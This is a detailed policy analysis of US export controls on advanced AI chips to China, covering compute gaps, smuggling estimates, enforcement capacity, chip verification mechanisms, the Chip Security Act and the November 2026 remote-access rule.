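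One of DeepSeek's main techniques, mixture of experts, divides a model into many parts and activates only a few for each piece of text. According to Tom's Hardware, DeepSeek's V4 model of April 2026 has up to 1 trillion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) but uses only about 37 billion at a time. This reduces calculation far more than it reduces the need for memory, which is China's tightest shortage. At 8 bits each, 1 trillion parameters occupy about 1,000 gigabytes, and a 950PR holds 128, so storing the model alone takes at least eight chips.

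Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) argues that scarcity probably prompted many of the efficiency innovations in Chinese models. This is plausible, but American companies also have good reasons to save money on computing, and nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have invented with unlimited chips.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated how fast such savings accumulate by comparing language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the computing power needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. The data end before DeepSeek's best-known models, so the current rate could be different.

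If algorithms became 2.8 times more efficient each year, the effective computing power of a country with a frozen stock of chips would grow about as fast as the world's hardware has recently. The country would still fall behind those that add chips, because they improve their algorithms too. If both sides gain 2.8 times from better algorithms and one side also triples its chips, that side's effective computing power grows 8.4 times. The ratio between the two sides triples, as it would without any algorithmic progress.

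The country with fewer chips can close the gap only if it improves its methods faster than its rival and keeps the rival from copying them. Preventing copying is difficult when companies publish their work. DeepSeek, for example, released V4 openly in standard formats that also work with Nvidia's software. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) also found, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, that much of the past gain came from methods whose advantage grows with computing power, so they help the side with more chips most. The main example is the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

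### The measured gap in computing power and models

Epoch's explorer of AI chip imports estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. That gives the United States about seven times as much. UDN reports that Bernstein, a research firm, put China at 14 per cent of the American level in 2025, which is almost the same ratio. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, so these figures understate what they can use.

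The gap between models is much smaller than a sevenfold difference might suggest. In January 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag of the best Chinese models behind the best American ones at seven months since 2023, with a range from 4 to 14 months. Some simple arithmetic shows why a large gap in computing power can produce a short lag. Suppose the leader has k times as much computing power, both sides' stocks grow by a factor g each year, and methods that both share improve by a factor a. The follower reaches the leader's current level after:

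lag in years = ln k ÷ ln(a × g)

With k at 7.2, g at 3 and a at 2.8, the lag is about 11 months. Across the range of estimates for a, it runs from about 9 to 14 months. Because of the logarithm, doubling the gap in computing power adds only about four months to the lag. A control can therefore deny a country most of its chips and still delay its best models by less than a year or two, as long as the country's own stock keeps growing.

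The measured average is a little shorter than 11 months. Chinese developers may devote more of their chips to training, or rent enough abroad to narrow the gap. They may also use distillation, in which a developer trains a model to imitate a stronger model's output and so benefits indirectly from a rival's computing power. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports that American companies have tried to prevent distillation.

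Chip shortages seem to affect the running of Chinese models more than their quality. The Asia Society article reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu had to cap new daily subscriptions to its coding service at 20 per cent of the previous level, and that DeepSeek's service often slows down. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But income also depends on prices and on what Chinese customers will pay for, so it is a poor measure of the chip shortage.

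Neither the computing gap nor the model lag isolates the effect of the controls. American companies have spent enormous sums on data centres since 2022 and would probably have pulled ahead without the controls. The Chinese government has also discouraged purchases that Washington would allow. UDN reports that regulators privately told companies to stop buying Nvidia chips and that Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang called large AI users traitors if they refused domestic chips. Epoch's series on the model lag begins after the October 2022 controls, so it has no earlier figure to compare with the present one.

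### Do controls speed up self-sufficiency?

Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with some corporate funding, argues in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (2026) that the controls have mainly helped Huawei. He says they protected the company from foreign competition and gave it customers whose money paid for research and new capacity. Chinese software companies then had a reason to write for its chips. Castro accepts that the controls caused delays and forced companies to use worse technology, but he thinks these setbacks will matter less than the stronger competitor the United States will face.

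The model of Clayton and colleagues supports part of this argument. In it, companies that expect a supplier to cut them off move some production home beforehand, which weakens the threat. The model does not give the size of this effect for chips.

The Asia Society article responds to others who make the same argument. It says China began its drive for self-sufficiency in 2014 and has spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it. In its view, the controls didn't create the ambition but forced companies to rely on inferior products at a critical time. The article cites SMIC's costs and yields, and shortages of memory and packaging, as evidence that substitution is slower and of lower quality than critics claim. It adds that selling Nvidia chips to China would free Huawei's chips for export.

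The two sides often argue about different things. The controls may be making China try much harder even as it falls further behind, since its rivals are also advancing. Huawei's output nearly doubled in 2026 but remained a tiny fraction of Nvidia's in computing power. A ban on finished chips gives Huawei customers, much as a high tariff would, while a ban on chipmaking equipment limits how many chips it can make for them. Castro's argument is therefore much stronger against the chip ban than against the equipment ban.

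Company results are weak evidence for either side. CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was seven times that of a year earlier, but its president credited both higher prices during a memory shortage and greater capacity. The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m* reports that SMIC was using 97.3 per cent of its capacity, but this covers all its factories, including those that make ordinary chips. The AI boom would have raised demand for Chinese chips even without controls.

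A better test would compare China's progress in restricted and unrestricted products. If the controls sped up substitution, progress since 2022 should have accelerated more in the restricted products, relative to the earlier trend in each. Researchers would need to measure yields, costs and performance as well as sales, and allow for subsidies and the AI boom, both of which favoured AI chips over most others.

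Any relaxation of the controls offers another test, because it shows whether buyers return to American chips. If they do, they were buying Huawei's mainly because they had no choice. If they don't, domestic chips may now be good enough, or Beijing may not be letting them return. Interviews with engineers and data on which chips developers train on could help separate these explanations. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek is training its next main models on Huawei chips.

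Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, quotes unnamed Chinese observers in the state-run Global Times who say that substitution will continue whether Washington tightens or relaxes its rules. If they are right, lifting the controls now would not restore China's old dependence, even if Castro is correct about what the controls caused.

Huawei's output in 2027 should give clearer evidence about the pace of substitution, because Epoch expects Huawei to have used up its stockpile of foreign memory by then. If Huawei, using Chinese memory, raises its computing output well above 4 per cent of Nvidia's, the Asia Society's assessment will look too dismissive. If the share falls towards 1 per cent, much of Huawei's apparent progress will have depended on foreign parts.

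## Whether chip controls can be checked and enforced

Huawei's need for foreign parts would matter less if it could keep smuggling them in, and Chinese buyers also smuggle in finished Nvidia chips. How much a control keeps from these buyers depends on whether anyone can check that the goods stay where they are legally allowed to be, which is much easier for a lithography machine than for a chip.

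### From one seller to millions of chips

To enforce a ban on EUV machines, a government has to know that ASML has not shipped one to a barred country. ASML knows where it delivered each machine, and its engineers service them, so a buyer could hardly move one without ASML finding out. There are also few places a machine could go. Ansari puts the number of factories making chips finer than 14 nanometres at fewer than two dozen in 2023.

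Enforcing chip controls requires checking that a chip reaches the correct address and stays with its buyer for the years it remains useful. Server makers, distributors and cloud companies may all handle it on the way. Having few manufacturers doesn't solve this problem, and even TSMC made millions of dies for Huawei.

A chip can stay in the data centre where it belongs and still serve a barred customer, so an inspector needs the operator's customer records as well as a count of the hardware. Electricity meters help find large sites, but Ansari notes that they can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation. Software that classifies workloads has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but only where nobody was trying to disguise it.

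| Stage | What a government must establish | Sellers or operators | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machine | Nobody shipped it to a barred country | One seller | Fewer than two dozen factories finer than 14 nm (2023) |
| AI chip | It is still with its approved buyer | A few designers, many server makers and resellers | About 5.9 million Nvidia processors in 2026, and 800,000 of Google's TPUs from Broadcom in one quarter |
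| Data centre | It serves the customers it declares | Three large cloud companies and many smaller ones | About 140 sites above 100 megawatts (2023), plus smaller ones |

The processor figures come from Epoch AI and cover one year's output. An inspector would also have to track chips made in earlier years.

### Estimates of smuggling

The earlier figure of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimated the amount of smuggling in two ways. One estimate starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that chips equivalent to about 282,000 H100s left legal supply chains or went missing. Epoch reduced this number to account for allegations that may be wrong and chips that may never have reached China, then increased it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000.

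The other estimate starts from China's grey market. Epoch multiplied the estimated number of dealers in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, which gave about 700,000. Epoch combined the two estimates to get the central figure, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

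The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch assumed that investigators find about a quarter of smuggled chips, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. If investigators found 100,000 chips, the true total would be 1 million at a detection rate of 10 per cent and 125,000 at 80 per cent. No one has measured the rate for chips, so Epoch drew on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud for its central assumption.

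Two cases also make up almost nine-tenths of the alleged total. One involves servers from the American company Super Micro, and the other involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia could account for about 86,000 of these at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may be in China, but the gap doesn't prove it, and Epoch allowed for the possibility that none went there.

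Other estimates are of a similar size. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024 alone, and Epoch reports the central estimate as 140,000. The CNAS evidence included a search of three Chinese online marketplaces, which found 132 listings for restricted chips. CNAS (2025) calculated that the sellers' claimed stocks implied about 100,000 H100s, but called the data patchy and probably unreliable. ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. These estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch based much of its grey-market model on the same CNAS work.

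Trade statistics provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at about $17,700 each, the price implied by Epoch's figures for the Super Micro case. But two countries' records of the same trade can also differ for innocent reasons, such as how each classifies goods in transit.

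Individual shipments are much harder to find. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth $13.4 million. It counted only chips named in the documents and considers its total almost certainly too low.

### The criminal cases

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged a senior vice-president of Super Micro and two other men with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that, according to the indictment, two of the men directed a company in South-East Asia to order $2.5 billion of servers. The prosecutors also allege that the defendants used false documents and dummy equipment to get past audits. They did not charge Super Micro, which said the alleged conduct broke its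 rules.

The $2.5 billion figure is for orders, and the indictment specifically traces at least $510 million of servers to China. Epoch thinks other passages imply that more than half of the total went there. Nvidia responded by calling the existing enforcement mechanisms "rigorous and effective", which is hard to reconcile with a scheme that allegedly continued from 2024 into 2025.

In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. According to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), prosecutors described an Nvidia manager as the central figure, and the case is the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee over illegal exports.

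### How much leakage is too much?

If each of the 130 servers held eight chips, as Nvidia's standard server does, the lot contained 1,040 chips. Epoch's conversions imply that the closely related B200 has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so the lot was equivalent to about 2,600 H100s. A training run that needs 100,000 H100s, the size of the largest American cluster when CSIS wrote, would take 39 such lots. The Super Micro orders, which Epoch converts to 141,000 H100s, would be enough for the run if every server arrived. At the same average price, the $510 million of servers that the indictment traces to China would supply less than a third of the computing power the run needs.

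The share of chips that must leak to defeat a control depends on the control's aim. If the aim is to prevent every unapproved run that needs 100,000 H100s, the control fails once a single buyer gathers that many, which is 0.5 per cent of the roughly 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025. For a run four times as large, the figure is 2 per cent.

Suppose instead that the aim is to keep China below 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power (an invented target). Without smuggling, Chinese companies had just over 5 per cent, so smuggling could add nearly 5 per cent, or almost 1 million H100s, before China reached the limit. Epoch's central estimate of the smuggled share is 3.3 per cent, with a range of about 1.5 to 8 per cent. The control has therefore probably met this aim so far, though it has failed if the true figure is near the top of the range.

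Smuggled chips are also less useful for a single very large training run than their total number suggests, because they are spread across many buyers. One dealer told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described an order of 2,000.

### Officers, agents and money

BIS has to enforce these controls along with all its others, including those on aircraft parts and machine tools. In fiscal 2025 it made 1,840 checks on buyers and goods in 73 countries, nearly all after shipment, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. Export control officers at American embassies and consulates made about 88 per cent of the checks. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported that there were 12 of these officers in June 2025, which would mean about 135 checks each a year across all types of goods.

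Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* reports that BIS asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for fiscal 2027, including 290 new special agents, and wants to increase its officers abroad from 25 to over 65. Its 2026 budget, which Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* puts at $235 million, was less than a tenth of the value of the Super Micro orders. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $414.2 million, which would cover most of the requested increase.

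BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*. Penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Large fines don't recover the chips, and while they may deter companies that have legitimate business to lose, they probably do less to deter a shell company that can disappear after one order.

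Whistleblowers could help BIS find smuggling schemes sooner, since moving thousands of servers involves many people. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would pay them 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The House had not yet voted on the bill.

### Registries and inspections

Several technical measures could help each officer get more done. Ansari rates their maturity in four grades. Mechanisms in the top grade can be deployed now, near-term ones need engineering but no fundamental research, those that require R&D have no working prototype, and speculative ones are only concepts.

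A chip registry would give every advanced chip a unique identifier and record its owner from manufacture to disposal. An inspector who found a chip with someone other than its registered owner would know that something was wrong, but the registry couldn't show where a chip actually is. Ansari rates registries as near-term, with more research needed on identifiers that nobody can copy. The registry's record of who owns the world's AI hardware would be commercially sensitive, and an oppressive government could misuse it.

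Inspections are deployable now. They prove that certain chips were in a certain place on a certain day. Inspectors don't have to examine every chip, because a random sample is enough to reveal a large loss. If a fraction f of a site's chips is missing and the inspector looks for n chips chosen at random from the register, then:

chance of finding at least one missing = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5 per cent of a site's chips are missing, an inspector who looks for a sample of 60 has a 95 per cent chance of detecting the loss, even at a site with tens of thousands. But the inspector has to arrive with little warning and verify each sampled chip's identity electronically, or dummy equipment of the kind alleged in the Super Micro case could pass. Inspections are also labour-intensive, and the owner and the host country have to admit outsiders to a sensitive site. It is not yet feasible to carry out the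 most demanding inspections, which combine short notice, destructive testing of samples and continuous monitoring.

### Location from signal delay

A chip can also help to prove where it is. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual method. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip sends back a reply signed with a secret key that identifies it. Because no signal travels faster than light, the time taken sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

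greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and receives the reply 10 milliseconds later, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. Signals in optical fibre travel about a third more slowly, so the true limit is nearer 1,000 kilometres.

A slow reply is weak evidence of where a chip is. A chip in Malaysia on a congested network may take as long to respond as one in China, and the owner can always add delay. A quick reply can therefore clear a chip of suspicion, but a slow or missing reply only gives inspectors a reason to visit. The method also cannot stop a chip from working if it doesn't reply.

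Ansari rates the software version as near-term and cites an estimate that it would need several dozen landmark servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. The H100 already has security features that could sign the chip's replies to these servers. The method depends on the secret key staying inside the chip, because anyone who extracted the key could use it to reply from another device in an approved country. Stronger protection against physical tampering still requires research and development.

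The chip's owner loses fairly little privacy if the reply contains only an identity and a time, but has to trust whoever runs the servers and writes the software. Nvidia's system, for example, measures delays to servers that Nvidia runs. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned the company about whether such features could give the United States a back door. Nvidia denies this, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, and security specialists say a location check need not expose customers' data.

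### Limits built into the chip

Some proposals would stop a diverted chip from working properly. In one design, the chip needs a digital licence that a regulator periodically renews, and its performance falls to 1 per cent of normal if the licence lapses. Another design scatters thousands of small off-switches across the chip. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use less than half a per cent of the H100's 80 billion transistors.

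These mechanisms need little extra silicon, but Ansari finds that they all still require R&D. A licence would show that a regulator had recently approved a chip's use, and it could be tied to a location check. But whoever issued the licences could switch off data centres in other countries, and anyone who stole the signing keys might be able to do the same. Importing countries therefore have good reason to refuse such chips. Some designers suggest requiring several governments to approve a shutdown, but no one has worked out in detail how this would work.

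The limits must also withstand an owner who wants to remove them. Ansari expects existing security techniques to be able to deal with companies that merely want to avoid rules. Better-funded groups could attack a chip by measuring its power use or disturbing its voltage. A state laboratory could probably defeat the limits on any single chip by editing its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips would be impractical. Corrupting the design or the factory would be more effective for a state, because one hidden flaw would affect a whole production run. Ansari argues that the realistic standard is for tampering to leave evidence that inspectors can find, as in nuclear inspections.

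A different kind of limit would slow the connections between chips, so that nobody could join smuggled chips into a large training cluster. Ansari rates the version built into the chip as speculative. Slowing connections may also become less useful, because start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Any limit built into new hardware would not affect chips already in use.

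### Nvidia's objections

In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. If he were right, mandatory checks would be unnecessary, but later indictments and smuggling estimates have made his claim very hard to defend.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the checks mandated by the proposed Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the act, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do what it requires. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the staff put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account.

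Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would require some specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying chips' identity and location. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia would also check customers' sites after delivery, and that the software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre processors. Those processors amount to under 2 per cent of one year's production. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for customers who do not comply.

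The worry about trust is harder to dismiss. A foreign customer may accept a location check today but fear that the US government will later demand a remote off-switch. The two are technically separate, and a law could require one while forbidding the other, but that would reassure customers only if they expected the law to last.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. Supporters often describe it as a requirement to track chips, and Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* lists location verification among its main provisions. The committee's text, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), was looser. It gave the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip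 security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits.

Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that periodic audits give a dishonest owner time to prepare, whereas nuclear inspectors can arrive at short notice. She also thinks a year is too long. Buyers could use that year to stock up on chips that lack the mechanism, as Chinese firms did with memory before the HBM rule. The text covers re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so an older chip would need the mechanism if its owner moved it legally, but smugglers would presumably ignore the requirement.

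ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee's version of the Chip Security Act would require chip companies to report unapproved movements of their products, but would not force them to build in location tracking or remote shut-off. It would also let the Commerce Secretary waive some rules to protect American competitiveness.

The act's best chance of becoming law is the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that in early November 2026 the Senate's version already contained the act, but the Trump administration had not endorsed it. On 3 December, the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to include it in the final text, according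 to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet published or passed that text at the time of the report.

Eastland's sources said the bill had changed very little, and she describes it as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring. How well it could be enforced would therefore depend largely on which the Commerce Department chose. Location tracking by signal delay could cover millions of chips at little cost, while an inventory requirement would leave BIS relying on companies' own records and on inspections by however many officers it had.

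## How narrow chip controls became broader

The Chip Security Act would extend controls that Washington has already extended several times since October 2022. In most cases, BIS set a limit, companies designed products just under it or found a way around it, and BIS then changed the limit or wrote a new rule to cover the gap. In this way, a control on selling certain chips to China grew to cover the customers of data centres in Singapore and Brazil as well. But Washington also loosened its controls several times, so closing gaps was not its only concern.

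### Chips designed to fit the limits

Since 2022 Nvidia has offered China four main chips that fitted the limits of the day. The figures below follow from its published specifications.

| Chip | TPP | What made it exportable to China |
|---|---|---|
| A800 | 4,992 | Links to other chips at 400 gigabytes per second, below the 2022 limit of 600 |
| H800 | About 15,800 | The same slower links |
| H20 | 2,368 | TPP below 2,400, and performance density of 2.9, below 3.2 |
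| H200 | About 15,800 | A licence, possible since January 2026 for chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth |

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and a link speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Link speed matters because a large training run divides its work among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Nvidia's A100 reached both limits, so Nvidia slowed its links and sold it to China as the A800. It adapted the H100 in much the same way to make the H800, which was legal to export even though its TPP was more than three times the limit. DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on H800s, so the slower links can't have been a crippling handicap.

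In October 2023 BIS dropped its link-speed test, which brought both chips under control, and added limits on performance density. Without a density limit, a manufacturer could have sold one powerful chip as several small ones for the customer to join. Cutting a chip in half halves both its TPP and its area, so the density stays the same and each half remains under control as long as its TPP is at least 1,600.

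Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a die as large as the H100's, about 814 square millimetres, with most of the computing capacity disabled. Its TPP of 2,368 was just over 1 per cent below the 2,400 limit, and dividing that by the die area gives a density of 2.9. It would take almost seven H20s to match the computing power of one H100. But the H20's memory was faster than the H100's, so it was much better at running models than you would expect from its TPP.

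The October 2023 rules also covered more countries and goods. According to Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now*, which compares today's controls with those of the Cold War, BIS extended its licence requirements to 43 more countries, some of which had suddenly begun importing many more chips. It also added several dozen technologies and materials for making advanced chips. In December 2024 BIS added HBM, which Chinese firms had been stockpiling, along with software tools and 24 more types of chipmaking equipment.

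### A worldwide rule that BIS never enforced

When BIS adds countries to the list one at a time, traders can move to a country that is not yet on it. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS tried to solve this with the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world. The rule sorted countries into tiers with different conditions. It exempted small buyers, up to 26.9 million TPP per customer per year (about 1,700 H100s), according to National Law Review. It also controlled the weights (the parameters) of the most advanced models.

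In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster reports that the technology industry and partner governments had protested it. Their opposition is understandable, because most of the paperwork would have been for sales to countries that nobody was trying to keep from getting chips.

BIS took eighteen months to produce the replacement it had promised, and in the meantime companies were unsure which parts of the old rule still applied. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under Biden, told ChinaTalk that the checks on chip factories from January 2025 also went unenforced. Because Washington tried to close every route at once, it had less control for a time than a narrower rule might have given it.

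### Licences for the H200

Policy on individual chips reversed even faster. The Trump administration restricted the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again by August, reportedly in exchange for Chinese concessions on minerals. In January 2026, BIS opened case-by-case licensing for the H200, which has nearly seven times the computing power of the H20.

BIS seems to have fitted the new ceilings to existing products, whereas in 2022 and 2023 Nvidia had adapted its chips to the limits. National Law Review estimates that AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 20,919, which is 0.4 per cent below the ceiling of 21,000. Nvidia's B200 is far above the ceiling, at about 36,000.

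A licence permits a sale, but the customer still has to order the chips, obtain any permission Beijing requires and wait for Nvidia to deliver. Licences for 900,000 H200s, for example, would cover slightly more computing power than Epoch expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026, but would add nothing to China's supply if no one ordered the chips. Counting approvals as deliveries would therefore make the policy look far looser than it was in practice.

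Chinese companies seem to have ordered few H200s. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence and that there had been a "paucity of orders", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He attributed this to China's effort to build its own chip industry, which fits reports that Chinese regulators privately told companies to stop buying from Nvidia. Bessent gave no figures, and he was defending the administration's record. Chinese companies may also have wanted fewer H200s because they could rent newer Nvidia chips abroad.

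Trump has suggested that the policy will loosen further. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that he told Fox News the United States could allow sales of Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and B300, in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. This resembles the aim of staying a couple of generations ahead, which Sullivan abandoned in 2022.

### The limit on remote access

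H200 licensing had loosened the controls on sales to China, but the next rule tightened those on rental abroad. BIS released the rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. Four days before the release, Nvidia's chief executive had resigned over an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed. American authorities reportedly suspect the former Megaspeed executive of working for Chinese intelligence, which China denies. A former Biden official quoted in VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* thinks the scandal drove the rule. The scandal probably affected the timing more than the content, since the rule runs to 132 pages and the House had passed a bill on the same subject in January.

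The main provision concerns data centres outside the United States. A supplier needs a licence to send one of them advanced chips if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies from Macau or from 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A company counts as Chinese if either it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so a subsidiary in Singapore doesn't escape. Dividing the limit by the H100's TPP shows how many chips that is:

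12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data centre can therefore provide such companies with up to 757 H100s without a licence. The limit is lower for newer chips, and National Law Review calculates that 334 B200s or 223 B300s would exceed it.

This is a small but useful amount of computing power. With 757 similar chips, DeepSeek could have completed its final training run for V3 in about five months. A Chinese developer that needed 100,000 H100s for a run would have to rent from 133 data centres, each just under the limit. BIS anticipated this and adds together "linked data centres", which share resources and workloads as a unified whole. Sites that trained one model together would presumably count as linked. But a company that only wants to run finished models could rent separately from many small operators, because each copy of a model needs relatively few chips. The limit therefore seems likely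 to restrict training more than inference.

### Knowing the customer's customers

BIS relies on suppliers to find out who rents the chips. A supplier has to obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including checks on whether anyone in an embargoed country owns or controls them, directly or indirectly. If the data centre can't or won't provide this information, BIS presumes the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before the sale. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the duty can also extend to permitted customers who use the rented chips to train or provide models for a Chinese company.

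The obligation also continues after the sale. If a data centre starts renting more than the limit to Chinese companies, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs authorisation, even if the current operator had no part in importing the chips. The operator also cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign products with only a small American component. In effect, BIS is trying to control a chip for its whole working life, which makes inspection difficult.

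Alongside the new limit, BIS now interprets a rule from October 2023 as forbidding exports to a data centre if a Chinese company uses more than half of its computing power. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* reports that Nvidia adopted a similar standard early in November, when it told operators to get 51 per cent of their business from non-Chinese customers. But a percentage is a weak limit for a large site. A data centre with 100 megawatts for its servers could run about 78,000 H100s and rent 49 per cent of them, or about 38,000 chips, to Chinese companies. That is about 50 times what the new limit allows.

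The legal basis for the rule is uncertain. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its rules, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which the bill's sponsors described as an expansion of BIS's powers. The House passed the bill in January, but it has not become law, and WilmerHale questions whether BIS already has the authority for every part of the rule. BIS could reply that it has long regulated what happens to exported chips, and that renting them out is only one of their uses.

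The 90-day deadline for data centres that already serve Chinese companies falls on 17 February 2027. Some early news reports mistook it for a delay in the whole rule. The deadline applies to operators that provide "significant" computing power. BIS does not define "significant", but it appears to mean more than 12 million TPP. WilmerHale adds that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition these licences would lift. An operator that applies may also be admitting to conduct that BIS now considers to have been a violation since 2023, and which it recommends disclosing voluntarily.

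### Five more countries and a stricter test for chip designers

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. McGuire says the four Asian countries were the third-, fourth-, fifth- and eighth-largest importers of AI chips relative to their economies, and Brazil was building data centres for ByteDance and others. When BIS reviews licence applications, it will consider each country's own export controls and cooperation on enforcement. It can also add countries to the list.

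Recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt from the country licence if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report. According to National Law Review (2026), the report must list the companies involved, their ultimate parents, the destination, and the type, TPP and quantity of the chips. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* describes the result as a two-tier system in which Amazon, Microsoft and Google avoid the licences that local operators need. The exemption covers only the country licence, so the limit on renting to Chinese companies still applies to data centres that American companies operate abroad.

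Another part of the rule deals with Chinese companies that design their own chips and have foreign factories make them, as Huawei did through TSMC. Factories already had several ways to rebut the presumption that an advanced chip is a controlled data-centre product. BIS has now removed two of them if the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, certain other countries of concern or the five newly listed countries. Such a designer generally needs BIS's approval or authorisation.

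McGuire says that any Chinese company making a chip at TSMC on a 14-nanometre or finer process will now need a licence, subject to some technical conditions, even if the chip is for a phone rather than AI. He gives Xiaomi as an example and expects American phone-chip makers such as Qualcomm to benefit. BIS has accepted controls on a much larger class of chips because a factory has trouble telling what a customer will really use a chip for.

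### What the rule leaves out

The remote-access limit does not apply to a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products and content for users, as long as the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The system must do nothing else and must not generate new content. The exemption helps online shops and social media companies, but recommender systems run on the same chips as other AI. An operator could declare a cluster for recommendations and use part of it to train a language model. If the operator disguised the training, an inspector would have trouble noticing it.

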